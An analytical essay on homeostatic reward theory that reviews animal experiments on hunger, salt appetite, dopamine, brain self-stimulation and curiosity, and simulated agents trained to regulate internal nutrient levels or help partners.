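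Some evidence suggests that animals respond to an estimate of the food their bodies are getting. Koopmans, in *Regulation of Food Intake During Long-Term Loss of Food from the Intestines*, surgically joined eight pairs of rats and made some of them lose much of their food from the intestine. These rats did not eat more for five days, whereas rats normally compensate within a day if their food is diluted before they eat it. Their appetite seemed to follow what the mouth and gut had sensed, even though their bodies were getting much less. The results with glucose and fructose are similar, since a sensor that normally detects useful sugar can be wrong in both directions.

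K̂ could still become the adjustable number mentioned earlier, because a theorist can say that the gut sensed the food whenever food in the stomach turns out to be rewarding. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure K̂ separately or find cases that break the rule for correcting it.

Persistent flavour preferences may be a case in which reward does not depend on the expected effect on the body. In 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum paired a flavour with infusions of a starch-based sugar, and rats chose that flavour for 96% of what they drank. They went on preferring it through 4 to 40 days of tests in which it came only with water or with no infusion. In Duriez and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, an agent needed only 25 minutes to learn that a salty taste brought no sodium. One could explain the difference by assuming a much slower learning rate for flavours than for salt, or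 by supposing that the rats had come to like the flavour for its own sake. Under the second explanation, reward would no longer depend on the expected effect on the body.

The rats in the 1988 experiment also had unlimited food. The theory predicts that extra nourishment would be slightly unpleasant to a rat at its set point. The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the infusions were available all day and even a well-fed rat gets a little hungry between meals. Giving the infusions only right after meals would be a more informative test.

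A more radical alternative is that animals seek foods they like, whether or not they need them. The psychologist P. T. Young defended this hypothesis, but he also accepted that needs can change what animals like, according to an essay published by the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior (SSIB). One of his findings complicates inferring reward from choice. Young (1949) deprived rats of a food that they had previously liked less than another. In the familiar apparatus they kept choosing their old favourite, despite clear signs that their bodies needed the other food. In a new apparatus they chose the needed food straight away. This difference lasted for a few days. Habit is the obvious explanation, and an experimenter who had used only the first apparatus would have concluded that need made no difference.

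Boredom could also explain some of the slowing down within a session that homeostatic theorists attribute to satiety. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* argues that food and water in the mouth reward an animal as sensations, and that any sensation, including a light that the animal can switch on, becomes less rewarding with repetition. This doesn't explain why McFarland's doves stopped at the same total when they had tasted only part of the water.

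### Neurons that respond to need

If an animal computes a drive, the activity of some of its neurons should represent that drive. Stimulating neurons in the hypothalamus that release a substance called AgRP makes mice eat, and stimulating certain other neurons makes them drink. Duriez and colleagues describe a group of neurons in the brainstem, called HSD2 neurons, that becomes active when the body is short of sodium. Stimulating these neurons makes mice consume sodium they don't need, and inhibiting them makes mice that do need it consume less.

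The activity of hunger and thirst neurons depends on more than the present state of the body. In 2015 several laboratories found that AgRP neurons in hungry mice became less active within seconds of the mice seeing or smelling food. The following year, Zimmerman, Knight and colleagues reported that thirst neurons became less active within about a minute of a mouse starting to drink, long before the water had restored its blood to normal.

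So the neurons seem to track the state the body is heading towards. This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's sensory estimate, but it would change the timing of the reward. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of food and sees 1 unit that it expects to eat. If the neurons signal the drive, taken here as the square of the deficit, the drive falls from 9 to 4 at the sight of the food, and the rat gets the full reward of 5 before the first bite. Taking the food away would then have to cause a penalty of 5, or the rat could keep rewarding itself by looking at food it never ate. The quick response might instead help the animal stop eating or drinking in time. Duriez and colleagues mention that dehydrated rats stop drinking after 5 to 8 minutes, before they have recovered, partly because their stomachs are full.

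Experimenters also disagree about whether activity in these neurons is unpleasant. Berridge describes one study in which mice later avoided a flavour they had tasted during AgRP stimulation, and another in which mice worked to switch the same kind of neurons on. Mice worked to switch off stimulation that made them thirsty. Berridge suspects that some of the unpleasantness comes from unnaturally strong stimulation, and that gentler stimulation might be attractive.

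The mice that activated their own AgRP neurons are a problem for the idea that activity in these neurons is the hunger drive. Under homeostatic reward, the mice should lose by raising their drive, as a rat would by starving itself to enjoy a large meal. Either the neurons signal something else, such as the attractiveness of food, or eating has a reward beyond relief from hunger. Berridge prefers the first explanation. He points out that rats don't eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, but that a cue for food they ate while hungry can make them eat even when full.

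### Salt appetite and dopamine

Salt is useful for testing these theories because need can reverse its appeal. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when they are short of sodium. Berridge describes an experiment very like our earlier example of a rat that learns about salty water when it doesn't need salt and then suddenly does. Whenever a lever came out of the wall, a rat received a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and it soon learned to shrink away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rat's sodium overnight, for the first time in its life. The next time the lever appeared, the rat jumped on it and licked and nibbled it, before tasting the salt again.

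Homeostatic reward predicts this reversal, but multiplying a stored value by a positive number can't produce it. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the multiplying formula to Berridge, but he presents the experiment as evidence for incentive salience. In his account, incentive salience lets the body's state reverse a cue's effect. The experiment therefore counts against one formula for incentive salience, but probably not against the idea itself.

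Dopamine may change more slowly than behaviour. According to Duriez and colleagues, a cue for salt triggers brief bursts of dopamine only after it has been paired with salt many times while the animal is salt-depleted, and even then only when the animal needs salt. But Berridge links high activity in the dopamine system to the rat's immediate attraction to the lever. Both could be right if the attraction doesn't depend on brief bursts.

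The dopamine response to the taste of salt needs no training. In a sodium-depleted rat, the first infusion of sodium chloride into the mouth releases dopamine, while the same infusion has no effect on dopamine in a rat with enough sodium. A drug that blocks sodium channels on the tongue prevents the response, so the signal evidently starts with taste.

Duriez and colleagues asked whether homeostatic reward could reproduce these responses. They began with an experiment by Fortin and Roitman in which sodium-depleted rats chose between two bottles for ten minutes. Fourteen rats were offered sodium chloride and potassium chloride, and 15 were offered sodium chloride and lithium chloride. The rats largely ignored the potassium but drank about as much lithium as sodium. Lithium doesn't relieve sodium depletion, but rats can't at first tell its taste from sodium's.

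The simulated rats chose every 15 seconds whether to drink from one of the bottles or do nothing. A drink gave them homeostatic reward, calculated from its taste, minus a small penalty for the effort. Duriez and colleagues treat the resulting prediction errors as the counterpart of dopamine bursts. The model had six parameters to fit: the set point, the learning rate, the randomness of choice, the amount of sodium in a drink, the amount lost between drinks, and the effort penalty. Duriez and colleagues looked for values that made potassium 10% of what the agents drank, as in the real rats, and then used the fitted agents to predict dopamine.

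The fit is weak evidence because one percentage can't determine six numbers. It also provides little evidence about the shape of the drive, since Duriez and colleagues didn't fit the exponents n and m. The dopamine data are more interesting because the fit didn't use them.

They made three comparisons with these data:

- In five depleted rats that received ten infusions of sodium chloride, the first five released more dopamine than the last five. The agents' prediction errors also fell.
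- Sodium and lithium released dopamine in depleted rats, and potassium didn't. The agents showed the same pattern.
- Sodium released no dopamine in rats that had enough. The agents' prediction errors became slightly negative once they had enough.

For the first two, the differences between agents and rats weren't statistically significant. But with five or six rats per group, a test could easily miss a real difference.

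The prediction errors probably fell over the ten infusions mainly because the simulated rats learned to expect the salt, not because they needed it less. The rats started at 2 units of sodium and gained 0.38 units per infusion. If their set point was close to 212, the value in the two-bottle simulation, ten infusions made up less than 2% of the deficit, so the reward for each infusion would have hardly changed. An agent with a fixed reward for salt would show the same decline.

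The second comparison also follows largely from the assumptions, because Duriez and colleagues gave lithium the same estimated value as sodium and gave potassium none. The third tests the role of need more directly, but the match is less exact, because the model gives a negative error where the rats' dopamine stayed level. Duriez and colleagues suggest that background dopamine may be too low for a drop to show. Multiplying need by amount gives zero for a rat with no need, which fits the dopamine better. But unlike a drive that penalises excess, it can't explain why rats with enough sodium avoid strong salt.

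The model's predictions about lithium could test the sensory estimate. An agent that drinks sodium and lithium equally often gets the sodium it expects from only half its drinks, so it learns to value the taste at about half of what sodium is worth. Its dopamine response to sodium should shrink accordingly. An agent with only lithium should soon stop drinking it. Real rats might stop simply because lithium chloride makes them ill. A cleaner test would let rats drink sodium chloride and drain it from the stomach before they absorb it.

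Once the agent knows what a drink does, the model assigns no further reward when the body absorbs the drink. But in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022), Grove, Knight and colleagues found signals at this later stage. In thirsty mice, many dopamine neurons responded to the recovery of water balance tens of minutes after drinking, and others responded to nutrients in the gut. The mice also learned to prefer the more hydrating of two fluids, but not if the experimenters silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank.

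The late signal could be the error K − K̂, which corrects the estimate for next time, or it could be a second reward for the relief. If it is an error, it should shrink as a fluid becomes familiar and reappear when the fluid's effect changes. If it is a reward, it should stay just as large however often a thirsty mouse has drunk ordinary water.

### Overeating and body weight

Another SSIB essay traces the idea of a set point for body weight to rats with damage to the hypothalamus, which overate and then levelled off at a high weight. SSIB notes that Neal Miller and colleagues later showed how little motivation these rats had. This is odd if the damage raised their set point, because a rat well below its new set point would have a large deficit and should work harder for food than a normal rat.

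Keramati and Gutkin use the bonus for tasty food described earlier to explain overeating without damage. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units short of food returned to the set point on ordinary food, but settled above it on tasty food with the same calories. When given both, they preferred the tasty food and again ended up above the set point. Keramati and Gutkin cite as biological support experiments in which stimulating opioid receptors in the ventral striatum made animals eat more, especially high-fat food.

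Sweet-blind mice allow a rough test of whether taste increases how much animals eat. *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* compared normal mice with sweet-blind mice, which lack the TRPM5 gene, on a high-fat diet with and without chocolate. Normal mice ate 16 kcal a day without chocolate and 18 kcal with it, half of it from the chocolate. Sweet-blind mice ate 13 kcal a day either way, with only 3 kcal coming from chocolate when they had it. Taste therefore seems to increase how much mice eat. But the gene may affect more than taste, since mice without it also tolerate glucose better, and intake over a single day can't show whether the normal mice would eventually settle at a new weight.

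A bonus for sweetness could also explain why rats drink saccharin. Unlike an overestimate of saccharin's calories, the bonus would make the appeal last and would attract even a rat at its set point. Keramati and Gutkin use an overestimate to explain saccharin drinking and a bonus to explain overeating in the same paper, and their account would be better with a rule for when each applies.

On a settling-point account, an animal given tasty food gains weight because it eats more, until its heavier body burns the extra energy. The simplest version, in which intake doesn't respond to the body at all, can't be right for rats, because they eat more when their food is diluted. Koopmans' rats behaved more like this version, since for five days their intake didn't respond to what they were losing. A plausible compromise is that animals regulate the energy they sense over a day or so fairly closely,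 but their actual fat much more loosely.

Some researchers, including the biologist John Speakman, propose two boundaries for body weight instead of a single set point. The body defends itself against starvation below the lower boundary and against excess weight above the upper one. Between them, weight drifts with circumstances. We can write this as a drive that is 0 between the boundaries and grows as the square of the distance outside them.

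The two kinds of drive respond very differently to small bonuses and penalties. Suppose one rat has a set point of 100 units of fat, another has boundaries at 90 and 110, and each portion of food adds 1 unit. If the food is slightly tasty, with a bonus of 0.1 per portion, the first rat stops at 100, because another portion would raise its drive by 1. The second rat eats until it reaches 110, because extra fat doesn't raise its drive before then. If the food isn't tasty and takes a little effort to get, with a penalty of 0.1 per portion, the first rat still eats up to 100, but the second stops at 90.

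An experimenter could therefore look for large changes in weight after trivial changes in taste or effort, or overfeed animals slightly and see whether they eat less afterwards. A rat with a set point should cut back after even a small gain, while a rat with two boundaries should cut back only if the gain takes it past the upper one.

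## Behaviour that serves no bodily need

When a rat overeats, a homeostatic theorist can look for a bodily need that explains it, because eating normally serves one. It is harder to identify a need that a rat meets by electrically stimulating its own brain, or that a monkey meets by opening a window to look out.

### Brain stimulation

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner noticed that rats kept returning to the place where they had received a weak current in the brain. They reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) that rats would learn to press a lever for the current.

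In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how often rats would press a pedal to receive electrical stimulation of the brain. Each press delivered current for up to half a second. Without current, a rat pressed about 25 times in its first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With current, rats pressed at least 200 times an hour at rewarding sites and up to 7,000 times at the best ones. Of 76 electrodes that sampled the midbrain and forebrain, 36 were rewarding, 11 were punishing and the rest had no effect on motivation.

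The rats would work to reach the pedal, so they weren't just pressing it compulsively. When Olds made them run a maze to get to it, their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, although they hadn't yet had any brain stimulation that day. They would also cross an electrified floor to reach the pedal, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

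Some rats never seemed to get enough stimulation. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes nearer the front of the brain seemed to reach a limit. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a limited time each day to press a lever for either food or electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats kept choosing the stimulation until they starved.

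These rats were not keeping their bodies near their set points, but they might still have had a homeostatic reward function if the current added to the reward signal after the brain had computed it. Suppose each press adds 20 units. With the squared drive, a unit of food gives a rat with a deficit of d a reward of 2d − 1, so the current is more rewarding than the food until the deficit passes 10.5. If a deficit of 10 is fatal, the rat starves. A rat that planned far ahead would eat so that it could live to press again, but with γ = 0.99 per press, a death 2,000 presses away is discounted to almost nothing.

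A rat that presses one pedal all day is wireheading, which means raising the reward signal by acting on its source or sensor, without changing what the signal was meant to measure. This behaviour doesn't favour curiosity, empowerment or occupancy over homeostasis, because the rat learns nothing new, gains no options and hardly varies what it does. Like homeostasis, these theories can explain the behaviour only as wireheading.

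Olds thought his results greatly weakened drive theory. In the version he criticised, a drive is a massive stimulation of the nervous system and reward is a decline in that stimulation, so adding stimulation should not be rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin's theory doesn't equate drive with stimulation, so a brain could signal a fall in drive with more activity.

### Where the current enters

At some sites, how much a rat pressed for the current depended on its bodily state. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, though only at one strength of current. Another rat, which Olds had castrated, ignored even 55 microamperes when its testosterone was low but pressed for 15 after a testosterone injection. Across 16 rats, testosterone tended to reduce pressing at the sites where hunger increased it.

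Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that rewarding electrical stimulation of monkeys' brains activated some hypothalamic neurons that also responded when a hungry monkey received food. Stimulation at these sites may therefore imitate part of the brain's normal response to a meal, which could explain why it is rewarding.

The current probably acts at several stages, and at some of them need no longer matters. If it acted only like saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish, a hungry rat would get a reward from every press and never fill up. That would explain why hunger affects pressing and why the rats keep going. But a full rat should then find the current slightly unpleasant, and many well-fed rats pressed eagerly. Rats should also learn that the current brings no nourishment, as Duriez and colleagues' simulated rats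 learned about false salt, yet Olds's rats kept up the same rate for months.

Electrical current at some sites in the brain makes rats eat, and Berridge cites these sites as evidence against drive theory. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate in response to the current also pressed a lever for it at a high rate. If the current only made the rats hungrier, they should avoid it, so it must also be rewarding. Olds suggested that it might reach neighbouring hunger and reward cells at the same time.

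Addictive drugs raise the same question, since many of them increase dopamine. A drug may add to the reward signal, as a current does. Alternatively, repeated use may move a set point, so that the drug relieves a need it has created. Juechems and Summerfield cite a homeostatic model of cocaine addiction and point out that some shapes of the drive function let one goal, such as getting a drug, dominate all the others.

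An experimenter could halve the dose to test whether an animal takes a drug to maintain its drug level or because each dose adds reward. An animal that regulates its level should take about twice as many doses, while one that takes the drug for the added reward has no deficit to make up. But a set point that moves with use can't explain why the first dose is rewarding, so the two explanations may apply at different stages of addiction.

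### Information that changes nothing

Curiosity is harder for a defender of homeostasis to dismiss than animals' responses to electrodes and purified drugs, which are artificial. The defender can say that evolution never prepared animals for such things.

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka published the best-known experiment in 2009. Thirsty monkeys chose between two targets, and either choice was equally likely to bring a large or a small drink a few seconds later. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a symbol that didn't. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative target, although the information couldn't change the drink. Moreno-Bote and colleagues report that dopamine neurons respond to informative cues much as they do to juice, and that in later work monkeys gave up some of their reward for such information.

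Homeostatic reward predicts no preference here, because the monkey gets the same water at the same time from either target. It seems to predict the wrong choice if good news is rewarding by itself, as it might be, since some thirst neurons respond to the state the body is heading towards. Suppose drive is the square of the expected shortfall, and a monkey that is 3 units short of water will get either 2 units or none. If it expects 1 unit on average, its drive is 4. After an informative symbol, its drive is either 1 or 9, which averages 5. Finding out therefore raises its drive by 1 on average, and a monkey that discounts the future should delay finding out.

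Information gain explains the preference better, but not completely. The monkey eventually learns which drink it got whichever target it chooses, so it gains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats either way. The informative target only provides this information a few seconds sooner. A curious monkey would therefore need a reason to want information early. Discounting is one such reason, but a weak one if the monkey is patient.

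It's also possible that the monkeys used the information, for example by getting ready to swallow. Or they may have had a general taste for information, which selection favoured because information usually helps animals find water. Bodily need might then explain why the taste evolved but not what rewards the monkey, as with the well-fed rats that explored mazes.

Older experiments suggest that animals seek out many kinds of activity that serve no bodily need. Around 1950, Harry Harlow and colleagues found that monkeys would take mechanical puzzles apart without a food reward. Harlow attributed this to a "manipulation drive". The name suggests a need like hunger, but he had no bodily deficit to measure. Robert Butler later showed that monkeys would learn which of two coloured panels to push just to look out of a closed box.

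Learning doesn't explain all such behaviour either. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which mice worked for varied lights and sounds. Their preference lasted, and even grew, after they had become familiar with how their actions produced the lights and sounds, when learning progress should have fallen to zero.

### Which objective makes an agent behave like a fly?

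Kutscher and Keller, who also worked on the comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards described earlier, tested 20 such rewards against recordings from fruit flies. Brezovec and colleagues had made the recordings while nine flies, with their heads held still, walked on a floating ball in the dark for 30 minutes each. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

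Kutscher and colleagues trained neural-network agents to control a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second, each agent chose to walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop, or groom. Each agent trained for 50 million decisions in arenas with smells and obstacles, with one of the 20 objectives as its only reward. The team then put each agent on a virtual ball, switched off its sight and smell, and recorded nine 30-minute runs.

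The main score measures how well a statistical program could predict an agent's turns from its network's activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. It doesn't measure how well the agent predicts what a real fly will do. The score averages the accuracy for left and right turns, so random guessing scores 50%. The table also gives scores for predictions based on the agent's recent movement and on its raw sensations of its own body.

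| | Brain or network activity | Recent movement | Raw body sensations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | Not available |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Never Give Up (novelty) | 65.4% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Learning progress | 60.3% | 72.4% | 50.8% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 53.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% |

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", came first by almost 17 percentage points. At the start of each training episode, the computer gives the agent one of 50 labels at random. A second network tries to guess the label from what the agent senses, and the agent's reward is

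$$r_t = \ln q(z \mid s_t) + \ln 50$$

Here z is the label, s is what the agent senses, and q is the probability that the second network assigns to the correct label. The reward is 0 when the second network does no better than chance and ln 50 ≈ 3.9 when it is certain of the correct label. The agent therefore learns to behave in a recognisably different way for each label. This resembles empowerment, except that the agent controls its future through a whole strategy instead of single actions.

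Other objectives did badly. Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction, so Kutscher and colleagues couldn't score them. Two of the four versions of empowerment were among these nine, and the other two scored 50%.

Kutscher and colleagues conclude that DIAYN gives the best account of the flies, but this depends on what counts as a match. DIAYN's score is 15.6 points above the flies', while the novelty agent's is only 1.1 points below. They prefer DIAYN partly because its network activity predicts turns about 1.1 times as well as its movement does, the same ratio as in the flies. They also found that two components of this activity were related to turning and walking speed in much the same way as the two sides of the fly's brain region.

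The program can also score highly without the agent having anything like a plan to turn. Each DIAYN agent kept one label for a whole run, so if one label makes it turn mostly left and another mostly right, the program can predict the next turn by identifying the label. The high score from raw body sensations suggests that the agent's posture and movements contain much of the information needed to predict the turn.

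The fly data have the same problem. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Always guessing each fly's more frequent direction would score about 61%, not far below the 66.5% from brain activity. Predicting the turns of each fly separately would be a better test.

DIAYN did reproduce how much the flies differed from one another. The standard deviation of the logarithm of right turns divided by left turns was 1.90 for the flies, 2.27 for DIAYN and 0.34 for the untrained network. Some of this variation is unsurprising, because DIAYN rewards behaviour that makes its labels easy to tell apart, and Brezovec and colleagues attribute part of the flies' bias to how they mounted each fly on the ball. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution favours populations whose members explore in different ways. Evolution could do so even if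 no fly gets any reward for being distinctive.

None of the 20 objectives involved hunger, thirst or any other bodily need, and the simulated fly had no energy store. The study therefore compares intrinsic rewards with each other and gives no evidence about whether they beat homeostasis. Kutscher and colleagues also trained each objective only once, so luck may have affected the ranking. A fairer comparison would add an energy store and a homeostatic reward, then test all the objectives against both hungry and well-fed flies.

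Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a more direct clue about spontaneous movement, from recordings of mice in an open arena with no external reward. When a burst of dopamine coincided with a movement such as rearing, the mouse became more likely to repeat that movement, and its next movements became more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the dopamine may signal how unlikely an action was, which is the reward in the occupancy theory. But they say that the bursts coincided with movements at random, whereas a reward for unlikely actions should be larger after rare movements. The study still suggests that dopamine can reinforce a movement that meets no obvious need.

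### Money, status and other learned targets

Juechems and Summerfield propose a homeostatic explanation for some of these cases, in which people learn new set points for things such as financial security, moral worth or professional status. Reward is then the fall in distance from a person's goals as well as from the body's set points. A student who has decided to become a lawyer finds passing an exam rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal.

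A study of New York taxi drivers found that they tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. Suppose a driver aims for $200 a day and can earn $40 an hour on a busy day and $20 on a slow one. He works 5 hours on the busy day and 10 on the slow one, and earns $400 in total. If he worked 7.5 hours on both days, he would earn $450 for the same total time. A set point for daily income explains why he doesn't, although he may also be more tired after an hour with many customers.

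In an experiment published by Juechems and colleagues in 2019, people had to keep two assets in balance. On each trial, they chose between offers of lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended about equally on the sizes of the offers and on the imbalance in the zoo. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked how far a choice restored the balance, while activity in another part tracked the imbalance.

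This shows that people can keep track of two quantities and the gap between them, but it is weak evidence for learned set points. Someone who cared only about money would also try to restore the balance, since doing so earned more. With 2 lions and 6 elephants, an extra lion raises the pay to 3, while three extra elephants add nothing for now. Juechems and Summerfield concede that converting both animals to money limits what we can conclude. A stronger test would pay for the total number of animals. People who still chose one lion over three elephants would then earn 2 units less, which would show that they value balance itself.

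They also describe a gambling task in which total winnings made no difference to the best choice, yet activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracked the total. This is more interesting, because people didn't need to keep count. But a brain can keep count of something without finding it rewarding to reach a particular total.

Learned set points extend the theory only if we can identify them independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. If a taxi driver names his target in the morning, the theory predicts that he will lose interest in fares once he reaches it, a sharp change that an ordinary desire for money doesn't predict. If we infer the target from when he goes home, the theory predicts nothing, as with the invented set points discussed earlier.

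The theory also needs rules for how set points change. The easiest way for the student to close the gap between herself and her goal is to stop wanting to be a lawyer, and if that counted as progress, she would get the full reward at once. But if changes of goal didn't count at all, she could keep collecting reward by adopting goals she had almost reached.

Targets that rise with success cause a related difficulty. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that getting richer doesn't always make people want less money, and they allow a person's reference point to follow past experience. But if someone always wanted exactly $10,000 more than they had, their distance from the target would never change, so earning money would never be rewarding. The target has to lag behind gains in wealth, and the theory would need to specify by how much.

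Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people set goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they expect. But if reward is itself getting closer to a goal, it can't also explain why people chose that goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals serve more basic ones and that people pick up others from friends or advertising. Bodily need may still be the source of a career's value if the career matters because it pays for food and shelter, but this explanation works much less well for climbing a mountain.

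### Measuring the share of bodily need

The monkeys' choices are good evidence that bodily homeostasis is not animals' whole reward function, at least if reward means the signal that reinforces their behaviour. The share that homeostasis accounts for is unknown, because none of these experiments measured need and curiosity on the same scale.

Measuring how much water animals will give up for information could help. With the squared drive, a small amount of water is worth about 2d per unit to a monkey with a deficit of d. If advance information has a fixed value of 0.6, the monkey should give up about 0.1 units of water for it at a deficit of 3, and about 0.3 units at a deficit of 1. An experimenter could vary the monkey's thirst and see whether this amount changes as predicted. Even then, there might be no single figure for the share of bodily need, since water matters much less to a monkey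 that has just drunk.

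## Artificial agents built with homeostatic reward

Experimenters who write an artificial agent's reward function know its objective without having to infer it. They can therefore give the agent a homeostatic reward and see how it behaves.

### How a deep homeostatic agent works

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, built a simulated four-legged animal that needs two imaginary nutrients, red and blue. It lives in a walled arena with ten food balls of each colour. "Deep" means that its policy is a neural network with several layers. Twenty times a second, the simulation goes through these steps:

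1. The network receives 69 numbers. Of these, 27 describe the position and movement of the body, 40 show how close the nearest ball of each colour is in each of 20 directions, and 2 give the internal levels of red and blue.
2. The network turns these numbers into a force for each of the animal's eight joints.
3. The simulator moves the body and updates the internal levels. Each level falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raises the level of that colour by 0.1.
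4. The program calculates the drive, which is the sum of the squares of the two levels because both set points are 0. The reward is 100 times the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

Eating a ball gives a reward of 9 to an animal whose level for that colour is 0.5 units below the set point, because its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The reward is −1 if the animal is already at its set point. The animal dies if either level moves more than 1 unit from the set point, so an animal that never eats survives for about five and a half minutes.

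About every 300,000 steps, a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the network so that it is more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Yoshida and colleagues repeated this 500 times, or about 87 days of simulated life.

The artificial animals learned to walk to food, although nothing rewarded them for walking. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe movement as a side effect of regulating the internal state. The reward also included small penalties for tilting the body and for effort, which made training easier, so it wasn't purely homeostatic.

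Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several versions of homeostatic reward in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021) and found that the change in drive worked best. A penalty proportional to the drive would make the same behaviour optimal, so any advantage over that version must come from easier learning. Learning may be easier because the change in drive gives a clear signal when the animal eats, while a penalty only gets a little smaller.

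The 2025 review also reports that homeostatic agents have learned from images and controlled a real robot. In one study it describes, Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. This seemed to make learning more efficient in complicated environments.

### Balancing two nutrients

Biologists study how animals balance nutrients by giving them a single unbalanced food, so they must eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another. Suppose an animal would choose to eat 10 units each of red and blue nutrients, but its only food contains 3 units of red for every unit of blue. The table shows three ways it might compromise, all of which biologists have seen in locusts.

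| Pattern | What the animal does | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Gets as near as it can to its target | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance | Makes the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction | Eats until it has enough blue | 30 | 10 |

Yoshida and colleagues produced all three patterns with the same reward by changing the animal's metabolism. The animals followed the closest-distance pattern when the body handled the nutrients separately, the equal-distance pattern when an excess of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, and the no-interaction pattern when the body immediately discarded any red nutrient.

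Yoshida and colleagues tested the trained animals with the same mixture in every ball. They varied the mixture between tests from 20% to 80% red, and ran 20 tests of 8,000 steps with each one. The animals' intake mostly followed the expected curves, although the results left out animals that died. The closest-distance animals ate too much when the food was mostly red. When they were short of blue, they probably kept going to blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, even though a ball's colour no longer showed what it contained.

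Insects can learn about a new food within hours, whereas these networks stopped changing once training ended. Yoshida (2025) suggests that a network with a memory might adapt without further training. The agent senses the internal levels that determine its reward, so it could work out which of its recent actions were rewarding.

The match with locusts is partly built in, since an animal that can substitute one nutrient for another needs only the right total. In a more interesting experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the nutrients separate and gave blue up to 16 times as much weight as red in the drive. As the weight increased, the animals moved from the closest-distance pattern towards the no-interaction pattern. In the example above, a weight of 16 would lead the animal to eat 22.8 units of red and 7.6 of blue. A biologist who saw the no-interaction pattern couldn't tell from food intake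 alone whether an animal was discarding red or giving it little weight.

These simulations show that a mostly homeostatic reward is enough to produce walking, foraging and nutrient balancing. They don't show that animals use such a reward, because other rewards might be enough too. An agent rewarded for each second it stayed alive would also have to walk, find both nutrients and avoid a fatal excess. But it would have less reason to stay close to its set points, since being 0.5 units short isn't fatal. A better test would be to train both kinds of agent and compare how tightly they and real animals regulate their nutrients.

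### When agents help each other

Homeostatic reward as described so far does not reward an agent for meeting another agent's needs. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what would make one agent feed another in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their simplest simulation imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and at each step can eat it or pass it to a partner. A well-fed agent becomes hungry with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays hungry until it eats. The episode ends if either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row.

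The drive is about 0.05 when an agent is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. An agent that gets reward only for its own relief should always eat. Passing food earns it nothing and exposes it to a 10% chance of hunger, which costs about 0.29 on average. Yoshida and Man therefore added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Feeding a hungry partner now brings a reward of about 1.47, which easily makes up for the risk. The table shows how the agents behaved with and without this coupling.

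| | Not coupled | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can't see the partner's state | Rarely passes food | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Agent can see the partner's state | Rarely passes food | Passes food more often when the partner is hungry |

The same pattern appeared when the agent had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where both agents could move but occasionally had accidents. An injured agent couldn't move and died 300 steps later unless the other fed it. Only coupled agents learned to bring food.

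In another version, the agent saw only its partner's "expression", not the partner's energy itself. An expression was five numbers that depended on energy in the same way for the agent and its partner. The agent learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to estimate its partner's energy.

In the corridor, agents that could see their partner's expression but weren't coupled to it survived together for about 350 steps. An unfed partner starves after about 333, so these agents evidently gave almost no help. Coupled agents survived for about 2,100 steps when the coupling was their only information about the partner, and for 2,600 to 2,800 when they could also see its expression or estimated energy.

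Coupled agents gave some help even when the network that interpreted expressions was untrained, and they survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. An untrained network's output still changes as the partner gets hungrier, so in some runs it may have risen with hunger by chance. This would fit the large differences between runs.

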